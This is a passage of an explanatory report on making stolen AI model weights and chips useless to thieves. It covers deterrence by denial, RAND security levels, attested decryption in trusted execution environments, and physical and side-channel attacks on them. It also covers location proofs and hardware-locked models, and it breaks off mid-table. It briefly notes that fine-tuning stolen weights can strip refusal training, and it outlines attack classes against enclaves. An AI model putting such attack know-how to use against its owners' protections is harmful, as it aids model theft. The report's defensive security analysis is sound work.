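# Making stolen AI models and chips worthless to the thief

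## What thieves take, and what it means to deny them the benefit

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers that runs on specialised computer chips. A hacker or disloyal employee can steal the file, and a chipmaker usually doesn't know where its chips go after it sells them. Most security work tries to prevent such losses. A smaller group of measures is designed for cases where prevention fails, and aims to make what was taken useless to the thief, such as an encrypted file without its key or a processor that stops working when its licence runs out. Cloud companies and chipmakers already sell some of these measures, while others are still only proposals.

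### What weights and chips are worth

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to produce the next word. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers. Anyone who can read the weights can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) focused on protecting the weights because everything expensive about a model goes into them: the data, the algorithms and the computing time. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the research and development behind today's leading models in the billions.

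A thief skips nearly all of that expense. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two more things. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Nobody then monitors how the copy is used. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are often encoded in the weights too, and Gekker and colleagues point to research in which a fairly small number of further training examples removed them without making the model less capable.

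Some of a developer's secrets are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, so locking a single file can't protect them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with this kind of know-how, some of which an engineer could pass on in a brief conversation. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without access to the weights.

AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. A new chip contains no model, but it gives a thief the capacity to train and run models of any kind. People go to some trouble to get the best chips because they are expensive, scarce and, for some buyers, forbidden. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, revising the rules several times, and a trade in smuggled chips has developed.

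### Copied, diverted, seized

When a thief copies weights, the owner's file stays in place, so the owner may never notice. The owner also cannot take the copy back or stop the thief from making more. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps two, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

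The usual way to take a chip is diversion, in which a lawful buyer, or someone posing as one, passes it to a person or country that isn't allowed to have it. Often there is no break-in and the maker is paid in full. The injured party is the government whose export rule the sale evaded. Because a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place, a smuggler who wants the computing power of ten thousand chips has to move all ten thousand and find a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

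A lock on model weights has to hold against the best attacker who ever gets a copy, for as long as the model is worth having, because once one attacker has decrypted the weights, the plain file can go to everybody. Breaking the lock on a chip yields only one working chip, unless the same trick works cheaply across the whole product line. A chip lock can therefore be useful even if breaking it takes only a few thousand dollars and a week's work per chip.

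In the remaining case, soldiers, an armed group or the host government seize a whole data centre, including its chips, the encrypted weights and machines that were running the model a minute earlier with the keys loaded. RAND lists armed break-in and military takeover among 38 ways to get at weights. However, most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country working in secret, and it warns that developers will have a significantly harder time where intelligence services use state power in their own country. A seized building is harder to overlook than a copied file, so the owner has a reason to act at once. But whoever seizes it has genuine hardware in its approved location, and perhaps the people who know how to operate it.

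### Denial, punishment and the thief's arithmetic

Strategists have long distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with harm afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed or to benefit the attacker. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction in a 1959 monograph, and tried to join deterrence and defence in a single theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He was writing about the Cold War, where denial meant forces able to stop an enemy from gaining territory, and punishment meant the threat of nuclear retaliation. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) describes denial more generally as frustrating the attack, and punishment as inflicting harm far greater than what the aggressor could hope to gain.

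Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets out the attacker's calculation with a formula from Alexander George, another theorist of deterrence. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

$$p(C+R) > (1-p)B$$

where $p$ is the probability of retaliation, $C$ the cost to the attacker, $R$ the damage the attacker risks and $B$ the benefit of the attack. Take some invented numbers. A set of weights is worth 100 to a thief, the cost and damage come to 60, and the thief puts the chance of retaliation at 0.3. The left side is 18 and the right side 70, so the theft goes ahead. To prevent it by punishment alone, with the damage unchanged, the owner's government would have to push the chance of retaliation above 0.625. Now suppose that the weights are encrypted and the thief sees only one chance in ten of ever reading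 them. The benefit falls to 10, the right side to 7, and the theft no longer pays, although the threat of retaliation is exactly what it was. Schaub (2009) puts the same point in words: a threat of denial lowers the benefits of defiance, and a threat of punishment raises its costs.

All of this depends on what the thief believes. A thief who has not heard of the lock, or thinks it is weak, still expects a benefit of 100 and steals. Yamashita reports that Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A good lock that nobody believes in does not deter theft, but it still works as a defence because the thief cannot open the stolen file.

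Denial also has a practical advantage over punishment because it works without anyone finding the culprit. An encrypted file, for example, is unreadable whether or not the thief is known. Gekker and colleagues write that the American government can usually trace major cyber operations to their source, but that proof good enough to convince the public is harder to come by, which leaves attackers room to deny responsibility.

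Snyder thought that no absolutely sharp line separates denial from punishment. For example, a kill switch, which lets a distant party disable hardware already in someone else's hands, can do either. A government that uses one on smuggled chips denies the smuggler's customer the benefit of them. If it threatened to switch off a whole country's lawfully bought chips over a trade quarrel, the same circuit would serve as punishment.

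### Benefit denial

Snyder's idea of denial is broad enough to include a strong wall. Criminology has a narrower one. Ronald Clarke's work on situational crime prevention looks for changes to places and products that make crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. His list began with twelve techniques and had grown to 25 by 2003. *Refresher*, a page on the subject for police officers, reprints the chart of all 25 by Clarke and Derek Cornish. The copy in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists "target harden" as number 1, under increasing effort, and "deny benefits" as number 15, under reducing rewards. One way to deny benefits is to put ink tags on clothes in a shop. A thief can walk out with a coat, but forcing the tag off spills ink over it.

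Benefit denial is the form of denial in which a thief can still take something but gets little use from it. A guarded door, a network firewall or a short list of employees with access may also deter by denial, but these work by keeping the thief out and offer no further protection once they fail.

The chart draws this boundary slightly differently. It lists car immobilisers under target hardening and the disabling of stolen phones under the control of tools and weapons, both of which it treats as ways to increase the effort of crime. For AI, a more useful test is whether the measure takes effect after the theft, as disabling a stolen phone does. Immobilisers are a borderline case, because they stop a joyrider from driving the car away, but a thief with a tow truck can still take it and end up with a car that does not start. Clarke and Newman, in *Designing out Crime from Products and Systems*,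 proposed rating portable electronics on two scales, how tempting the product is in itself and how much security its maker has built in. Benefit denial is security that also makes the product less tempting, provided that thieves know about it.

### Keys and verified machines

A cryptographic key is a secret number. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can restore it. A common key length is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and a thief who tried a billion billion keys a second would need around 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one. Attackers therefore usually look for the key itself, or for a moment when the owner has already unscrambled the file, rather than guessing. RAND counts the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, as an advantage for the defence because so large a file is hard to move out unnoticed. Size doesn't protect the key in this way, since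 it is short enough to write on a slip of paper.

Encrypting a file on a disk (encryption at rest) or as it crosses a network (encryption in transit) is routine. Encryption in use is difficult because a processor ordinarily can't multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. The common solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine and from its operator. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation requires it. The data should stay secret even if an intruder controls the operating system. Running work inside TEEs whose identity has been verified is called confidential computing.

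That proof is remote attestation, a signed report by which hardware shows a distant party what it is and what software it runs. The signature depends on the chip's root of trust, the secret and circuitry built into it on which all its other security claims rest. (The RAND guide itself uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which is a different matter.)

Suppose a developer lets a hospital run its model on the hospital's own server. The developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps the key. When the server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and signs a report containing it. If the developer's key service finds that the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the approved version's, it sends the key in a form that only this TEE can decrypt. This step is called key release, and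 it lets the model run. Someone who steals the disk gets only encrypted weights, which are useless without the key. If someone installs altered software, the fingerprint no longer matches and the service doesn't send the key.

The developer in this example no longer has to trust the hospital's staff, but it does have to trust the chip, the key service and the approved software. Sources disagree about how far that trust is justified. The RAND guide repeats a vendor's description of such hardware as tamper-proof. Gekker and colleagues write that TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries, and that even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components. An attacker who compromised any one of these, they write, could expose the weights.

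### Three kinds of lock

The published mechanisms differ most usefully in what happens if the owner does nothing after the theft.

Some protections work by keeping the key away from whatever is stolen. The hospital's stolen disk is an example, and so is a model that its developer has altered to give good answers only to users who hold a secret. What the thief takes is useless from the start, and the owner doesn't need to know about the theft. This approach suits copied weights best. It protects a seized data centre less well, because the machines there may already hold the keys they need.

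Other measures, such as offline licensing, make permission to use a chip expire. The chip does a set amount of work, then stops or slows until it receives a new signed licence. Whoever takes the chip has full use of it until the licence runs out, and the owner only has to withhold the renewal. Such proposals mostly concern diverted chips, because a smuggler who hides a chip from inspectors still cannot sign a licence for it.

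The last group disables or destroys the asset. Tamper response erases keys or disables hardware when sensors detect physical interference. A kill switch works by remote command, so a chip that never receives the command keeps working. Location verification checks where a chip is, for example by timing signals between it and trusted servers. It does not disable the chip, but the owner can use it to decide when to refuse a licence or send the kill command. Mistakes do the most harm in this group. A licence withheld by mistake can be issued an hour later, but a false alarm that erases the only copy of a key leaves the rightful owner unable to use the asset.

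### RAND's security levels and the 2026 agenda

Much of the current vocabulary for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report, which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the report.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
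| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Keys in a management system; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Confidential computing, when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network; no back-up route to lost keys |

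Most of the measures in these levels keep thieves out. Every level includes encryption, but protection of the weights while in use appears only at SL4. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, takes its name from RAND's scale and sets out a first version of the requirements.

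In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues asked what the whole field of AI security should work on first. Participants in a 14-person workshop rated the importance of 68 projects. The top project, with a score of 46.89, was a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states, for instance through a commitment to sanctions, which is punishment in Snyder's terms. Two denial projects ranked a little lower, with confidential computing fourth (42.73) and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing and running weights eighth (35.54).

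The exact order of the projects matters little. The researchers converted ratings from 1 to 5 into a scale on which a 4 counts as 10 points and a 5 as 100, so a single participant moving from 4 to 5 would raise a project's average by at least six points, more than the gap between first place and fourth. The agreement about confidential computing is more informative, since opinions on it varied less than on any of the other 19 projects for which the agenda gives full figures.

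Confidential computing also had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of those twenty, at 0.02 compared with 0.18 for the deterrence strategy. The formula divides importance by the product of the effort required and one more than the number of existing efforts. A low score can therefore mean that the work is hard, that many groups are already doing it, or both. Both seem likely here. In mid-2024, RAND found that confidential computing was not ready for production. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues cited work on it by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic, but still described the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial.

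## Decrypting a model only inside a verified machine

The hospital in the earlier example received an encrypted model, and a key service released the key only after the hospital's server passed attestation. This is called attested decryption.

Two published designs give enough detail to follow how a model is decrypted only inside a verified machine. Both are for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The first is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The second is by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives the sequence of steps, and its *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party may and may not see.

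### Who has to trust whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design with three parties: the model's owner, the customer whose data go into it, and the provider that runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible thieves. The design also assumes that an attacker fully controls every computer, network and storage system outside the protected environment. NVIDIA divides the work among more parties, including a separate authority that releases keys.

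| Party | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Holds the weights but may not see customers' data | Defines the approved software; no access to the customer's stored data or logs |
| Customer | Supplies data but may not see the weights | Decides which data go in; may not see readable weights or keys |
| Operator of the machines | Guarantees that the hardware measures and signs correctly; may not see weights or data | Keeps the machines available and starts them correctly; may not see weights, keys or decrypted memory |
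| Whoever runs the key service | The model owner or the cloud provider, depending on where the service sits | A separate authority that enforces the release policy |
| Supplier of the protective technology | Must deliver hardware and software without serious flaws or planted code | Must implement the protection correctly and supply patches |

Everyone in both designs has to trust the chipmakers. In NVIDIA's sequence, a chipmaker's own online service may also check the evidence its chips produce.

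### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose that the thief is one of the hospital's system administrators.

The developer first encrypts the weights and the architecture with a data key. It then commonly encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside the key service. An administrator who copies the encrypted file gets only scrambled data, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the developer can keep the file in ordinary cloud storage. They warn that an insecure backup of the weights elsewhere could defeat this protection.

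The hospital's server then starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor manages it and can normally read all of the virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. The GPU also starts in a confidential mode and sets up an encrypted connection to the processor. The virtual machine starts from a software image that the administrator can copy, but the image holds only a general program for loading and running models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic rule out putting any of the owner's secrets in the image, because anyone who has it can reverse-engineer it.

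As the software loads, the hardware computes fingerprints of it, called measurements. The processor signs a report containing these measurements, and the GPU signs its own report. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the protected program also creates a fresh pair of keys, and the signed report includes the public one. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it. An administrator who intercepts the report learns what software is running and how to encrypt a message to it, but can't use either to read the weights.

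The key service must check the reports before releasing the key. In NVIDIA's sequence, a program in the virtual machine sends them to a key broker, which passes them to an attestation service. That service compares the measurements with a list of known good values and may send some of the evidence to Intel or NVIDIA to check. If everything matches, the broker returns a token that the virtual machine can exchange for the key. An administrator who has altered the software can't get the key this way, because the measurements won't match.

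Keeping the list of good values up to date is a large job. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, manufacturers fitted millions of machines with chips that record what a computer has booted, but nobody built the infrastructure to supply remote checkers with the correct values. The blog cites a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of organisations called validating attestation a top challenge. It also notes that in 2022 some vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

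The service encrypts the data key with the public key from the report and sends it to the virtual machine. The administrator can record this message too but cannot decrypt it without the private key. The virtual machine decrypts the data key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

From this moment, readable weights exist on the hospital's premises. An administrator who copies the virtual machine's memory with the normal tools gets encrypted data. The GPU's memory may have weaker protection. The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that NVIDIA's H100 guards this memory with access controls but does not encrypt it while the model runs. The administrator may also be able to query the model and use the answers for distillation, which encryption does not prevent.

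If the administrator unplugs the server and takes it home, the memory loses its contents and only the encrypted file remains. The server needs the key again when it restarts. But if the policy covers only hardware and software, the same server running the same software will pass the same checks at the administrator's home, as long as it can reach the key service.

The operator can always switch the machine off, block its network connection or refuse to start it, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to prevent this. That is a serious weakness for a paying customer, but it hardly matters for benefit denial, because cutting the power doesn't make the weights readable. A thief who seizes a data centre has more reason to leave the power on, because refusing to release the key again has no effect until the next start. Until then, the thief may have a working model, though not a copy to take elsewhere.

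### The people who control the key

The design moves the power to expose the weights from the many people who maintain servers to the few who control the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that anyone who can edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the weights, by changing it to give themselves access. A thief could therefore get the weights without attacking a processor, by bribing or tricking one administrator or taking over that person's account. NVIDIA also lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its architecture does not protect against.

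How many people have this power depends on where the key service runs. The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But the provider then controls both the encrypted file and the key, although the design was meant to avoid trusting it with the weights. A developer can instead run the service on its own computer, so that the provider has no part in the decision. The developer then has to secure the connection, protect the keys and write software that checks the reports correctly, and a mistake in any of these can expose the weights.

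The key service can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, the security levels meant to stop state attackers, as effectively including this. They add that it is difficult in some current systems, where the protected machine has no permanent storage and would lose the key when switched off. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved machine needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an intruder fewer chances to use it.

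### Approved software can still be faulty

Attestation does not detect bugs in the software it identifies. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the protected machine, the measurements are still correct, so the service releases the key and the attacker can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the operating system and PyTorch, a widely used AI library, as possible sources of such a flaw. They recommend a small program with as little outside code as possible.

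They also want every party to be able to read the source code. Whoever turned it into a working program could still have slipped something in. A reproducible build always produces exactly the same program from the same source, so each party can check for tampering by building its own copy and comparing it with the one in use.

When somebody finds a flaw in the approved program, the owner has to install a better version and remove the flawed one from the release policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which still passes attestation, and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the possible consequences devastating.

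Information can also escape through side channels, which are traces such as timing or memory activity that indirectly reveal something about the data. NVIDIA also excludes these from its protection. The timeline in Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through a side channel, and TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from encrypted virtual machines. TDXRay is more a threat to customers' privacy than to the weights, but it shows that encrypted memory can still reveal a lot.

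### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell GPUs

Few companies would accept this protection if it halved their chips' output. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance loss on one server with an Intel Xeon 6767P host and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice, with the same disks, model and GPUs, and changed only whether the GPUs and the virtual machine were in confidential mode.

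| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software, 72-billion-parameter model | Under 1% in most tests |
| One GPU, unpatched software, 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |

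The arithmetic inside the GPU is almost unaffected. Most of the cost comes from communication, beginning with the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. In confidential mode each command takes about 12 microseconds longer, so the extra time for one step of text generation is roughly

$$t_{\text{extra}} \approx n \times 12\ \text{microseconds}$$

where $n$ is the number of commands in the step. In one test a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands per step, which predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, a delay of 2.28, and output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. The server was answering only eight requests at a time. With more requests per step the steps take longer anyway, and the fixed delay matters less.

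Software can remove most of this slowdown by recording a long series of commands and sending it as one. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The worst figures in the table have a related cause, which is that unpatched software makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the processor. A patch lets the GPU keep working in the meantime. Asad and Grunseid note that the patch was not yet standard in the common programs for serving models, so a company that turned on confidential mode without adding the patch could see these larger slowdowns at first.

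The other slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs that share a model, which made transfers roughly 10 to 18% slower. Software can't remove this slowdown, but spreading a model over fewer GPUs reduces the traffic. It affects short answers most because much of the traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

Loading the model is slower in confidential mode, at 3.5 gigabytes a second compared with 51.6. Loading 150 gigabytes of weights onto a GPU would take about 43 seconds instead of 3, a minor delay for a server that then runs for weeks. Confidential mode also reserved 700 megabytes of each GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory and did not increase power use.

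Given these figures, overhead is a weak objection to protecting inference on a well-configured server. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only its overhead, so the figures are not evidence that it works. Their measurements also leave out the time needed for attestation and starting the virtual machine.

### Chips and training runs without the lock

A developer that encrypts its weights on NVIDIA GPUs gains little if it also runs them unprotected on another company's chips. NVIDIA's H100, which shipped with confidential computing in July 2023, was the first GPU to support it. Around the beginning of 2026, elsiejang1 surveyed the accelerators (GPUs and other chips that speed up AI work) used by leading American developers. Judging from public documentation, only NVIDIA's had confidential computing built in. Anthropic was using chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon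 at the time.

For chips without built-in support, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the accelerator to a protected environment on the main processor. They call this approach "not airtight", and data travel between the two unencrypted. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google took a different precaution in Private AI Compute, a service that runs models for its Pixel phones, by disabling shell access, which administrators use to change software, on the servers holding its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Phones reached these servers through other machines with encrypted memory. These measures make an intruder's work harder but don't encrypt the weights inside the TPU.

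Google announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026. The chip has a secure enclave, another name for a TEE, that isolates both customers' data and model weights, according to Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. AMD, which supplies the main processors, describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google passed over its own processor because Google's audited software for confidential computing runs only on the type of processor that AMD and Intel make.

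Customers can't use the TPU 8tx yet. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it as "coming soon", and the two versions listed as generally available are older. Google has begun letting customers install TPUs in their own data centres, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google can't rely on its own guards and staff to protect what runs on TPUs there.

Training is a larger gap, because the weights are readable throughout training unless the whole cluster is protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training outside their design but mention two ways to protect the weights. A developer can harden the training servers as well as possible, then encrypt the finished weights and destroy the readable copy. Or it can train inside a TEE, so that even its own employees never have readable weights.

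The second way is hard with current equipment. elsiejang1 reports that the H100's generation did not support confidential computing for large training runs. Blackwell does better, but Asad and Grunseid measured its 10–13% slowdown for training within a single server. Large clusters spread thousands of GPUs across many servers and normally use a fast route that carries data directly between GPU memory and the network. Confidential mode blocks this route and sends the data through the main processor instead. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training. A newer standard for connecting devices securely could restore the direct route, but the hardware and software for it were not yet available on the system they tested. Google describes even the 8tx as suited to inference and small-scale training.

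### When the thief owns the machine

The attacks described so far are made through software. The hospital's administrator, a dishonest data-centre technician or an army that has seized the building can also physically open the server.

In 2025 researchers published two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that broke the guarantees of leading TEEs, including some made by Intel and AMD. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) puts the cost at under $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that such attacks expose the contents of protected memory. On some processors they also expose the key that signs attestation reports, which lets the attacker forge reports. A key service that accepts a forged report would send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine.

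Intel and AMD say in their security advisories that their products are not meant to withstand attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's architecture is not meant to withstand physical attacks either. Sakurai writes that a real fix requires changes to the processor hardware, and that waiting for one is not realistic as of 2026. An earlier Intel design for consumer chips resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

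The manufacturers' position is reasonable for many customers. A bank that rents a server in a guarded building mostly fears hackers and the provider's remote administrators, and the encryption is useful against both. Unmitigated Risk attributes part of the problem to how Intel's technology was reused. Intel designed its first widely used TEE for tasks such as protecting films on home computers, where the expected attacker was the machine's owner, who could gain only one film or one key. Companies later used the same technology to protect far more valuable secrets.

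The stakes are much higher with model weights. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims to make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". If skilled labour and failed attempts raised the price of the attack a thousandfold, to $1 million, it would still be little more than 1% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. RAND's SL4 requires TEEs with protection against physical attacks, so a processor that can be broken by a physical attack doesn't meet the requirement, however well its encryption protects against hackers.

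The defences aimed specifically at the 2025 attacks are designed to send the key only to machines in places where nobody could carry out such an attack. A developer could instead put the processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its keys when opened, or alter the model so that it depends on a secret and needs no TEE.

### Proving where a machine is

Ordinary attestation shows that a genuine processor is running the approved software, but not where that processor is. A thief can therefore buy the right server, start the approved software at home and present a valid attestation report. To close this gap, Rezabek and colleagues add a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a computer started. This report carries the cloud provider's certification. Their system checks that both reports come from the same physical machine, so a thief can't combine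 a report from a server at home with one from a real data centre.

Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors, and proved in a formal model that it works even if the software on the host machine is malicious. The proof relies on the data centre being honest. They treat the provider as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", arguing that it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own customers' machines.

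TEE Anchor does not use the TPM. Every processor of the relevant types has a unique identification number, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate for it. An organisation signs a certificate for the number of each machine it owns. A key service could then check the ordinary attestation report and confirm that the processor's number matches the one in the organisation's certificate. Sakurai found that this added about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems, whereas the TPM reports used in Proof of Cloud take 300 to 550 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for protecting weights, because the machine needs the key only when it loads the model. More importantly, an organisation can cancel the certificate of a lost or sold machine without waiting for the chipmaker.

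Several similar schemes exist. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies their machines, and Intel has a system of ownership certificates for its processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, despite its name, is separate from Rezabek's system, although it can use that system as evidence. Its members keep a shared register of processors and their locations, and add a machine only after checks that can include an in-person visit and a majority vote.

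These defences would all help against a thief with a server at home, but none helps much against a thief inside the approved building. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, as well as hardware tampered with before delivery. A certificate showing that a server belongs to the hospital does not reassure a developer who fears the hospital's staff. The defences require the owner of the weights to trust the operator again, at least to guard the building, although confidential computing was originally attractive because it removed the need for that trust.

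A cloud company's concern for its reputation also protects weights less than it protects ordinary customer data. The company would lose business if it spied on a bank, but a government that orders it to open a server doesn't bear that loss. After an armed seizure, the company may have no say. The machines still have their certificates, so the owner of the weights has to notice the seizure and either have the certificates cancelled or stop the key service before anyone restarts the machines. Even then, the machines that are already running have readable weights in memory, and the soldiers have the physical access needed to extract them.

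### One leak ends the protection

A thief who extracts the decrypted weights from one machine never has to contact the key service again. The developer can repair the flaw, change its keys and cancel certificates, which protects other copies and future models but doesn't make the stolen file unreadable again.

This makes the number of locations important. If each of $n$ locations has an independent chance $p$ of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is

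$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 1,000 customer sites has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model's weights, the chance that at least one site leaks them is 63%, and a single leak gives the thief the whole model. If the same sites held locked chips and one lock failed, the owner would lose control of only about 0.1% of the chips. These numbers are only an illustration, and real failures would not be independent. A flaw in a common processor could expose every site at once, and a competent thief would look for the worst-guarded site instead of choosing one at random.

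A developer that keeps its most valuable model in two guarded data centres is therefore much better protected than one that sends encrypted copies to a thousand hospitals, even if both use the same processors and key service. But attested decryption appeals most to the second developer, because it is supposed to make distant, lightly guarded machines safe enough to use.

### Keeping the encrypted file for later

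A thief who can't decrypt a stolen model today can keep the file and wait. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", among the risks of their design. The thief might later get into the key service, or somebody might find a weakness in the encryption or build a quantum computer powerful enough to break it. Any of these could happen years after the theft, so a period without signs of misuse doesn't mean the model will stay protected.

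Trying every possible key is infeasible, and a stolen key seems the more realistic danger. Quantum computers mainly threaten the public-key methods that protect the data key on its way to the machine, and are much less of a threat to the encryption of the file itself. A thief who had recorded both the file and the message containing its key might one day decrypt the message and then the file, unless the key service had used a method designed to resist quantum computers.

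A stolen encrypted model loses commercial value as newer models overtake it. It doesn't become less able to help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, although defences may improve. Changing the key doesn't protect the stolen copy, which the old key still decrypts. The owner therefore has to destroy every copy of the old key, or keep the key secure for as long as the model could do harm.

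## Models that work only with a key or on one kind of chip

Attested decryption must eventually make the weights readable, and a thief who gets them then has a fully working model. Several research groups have tried to build a lock into the model itself, so that a thief who can read every weight still gets poor answers without a key or on the wrong chip. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes such locks as a complement to TEEs, useful once a copy has left the protected machine.

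*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests two kinds of lock. A soft lock lets the model run on unauthorised hardware, but slowly or inaccurately. A hard lock scrambles the weights with a number derived from the authorised chip, so the model does no better than guessing on other chips. Both assume the thief has the weights and the architecture but no authorised chip.

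### Slow or inaccurate on the wrong chip

Developers often shrink a finished model to make it run faster. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Chips differ in which of these methods they support. Only two of the ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared could calculate directly with 4-bit whole numbers.

A soft lock uses these differences by training the model to work well in one form and badly in another. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. To create the lock, Clifford and colleagues minimise this instead:

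$$L_{\text{lock}} = L(f_a(x), y) + \lambda\,(\epsilon - L(f_u(x), y))^2$$

$x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct answer, and $L$ is the loss. $f_a$ is the model in its authorised form, and $f_u$ is the same model in its unauthorised form. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the unauthorised form has a loss of $\epsilon$, which is set high on purpose, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 5$. A loss of 5 typically means that the model gives the right answer a probability of less than 1%. If the unauthorised form still works well, with a loss of 0.2, the second term adds about 23 to the total, and training changes the weights to make that form's answers worse.

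Clifford and colleagues tested soft locks on three image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50 and ViT-B) and on BERT, a small language model that they used to classify text. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Unauthorised change | Locked model, authorised form | Locked model after the change | Unlocked model after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 image categories | Prune 25% of weights | 93% | 10% | 93% |
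| ResNet50, 100 image categories | Prune 25% of weights | 78% | 1% | 77% |
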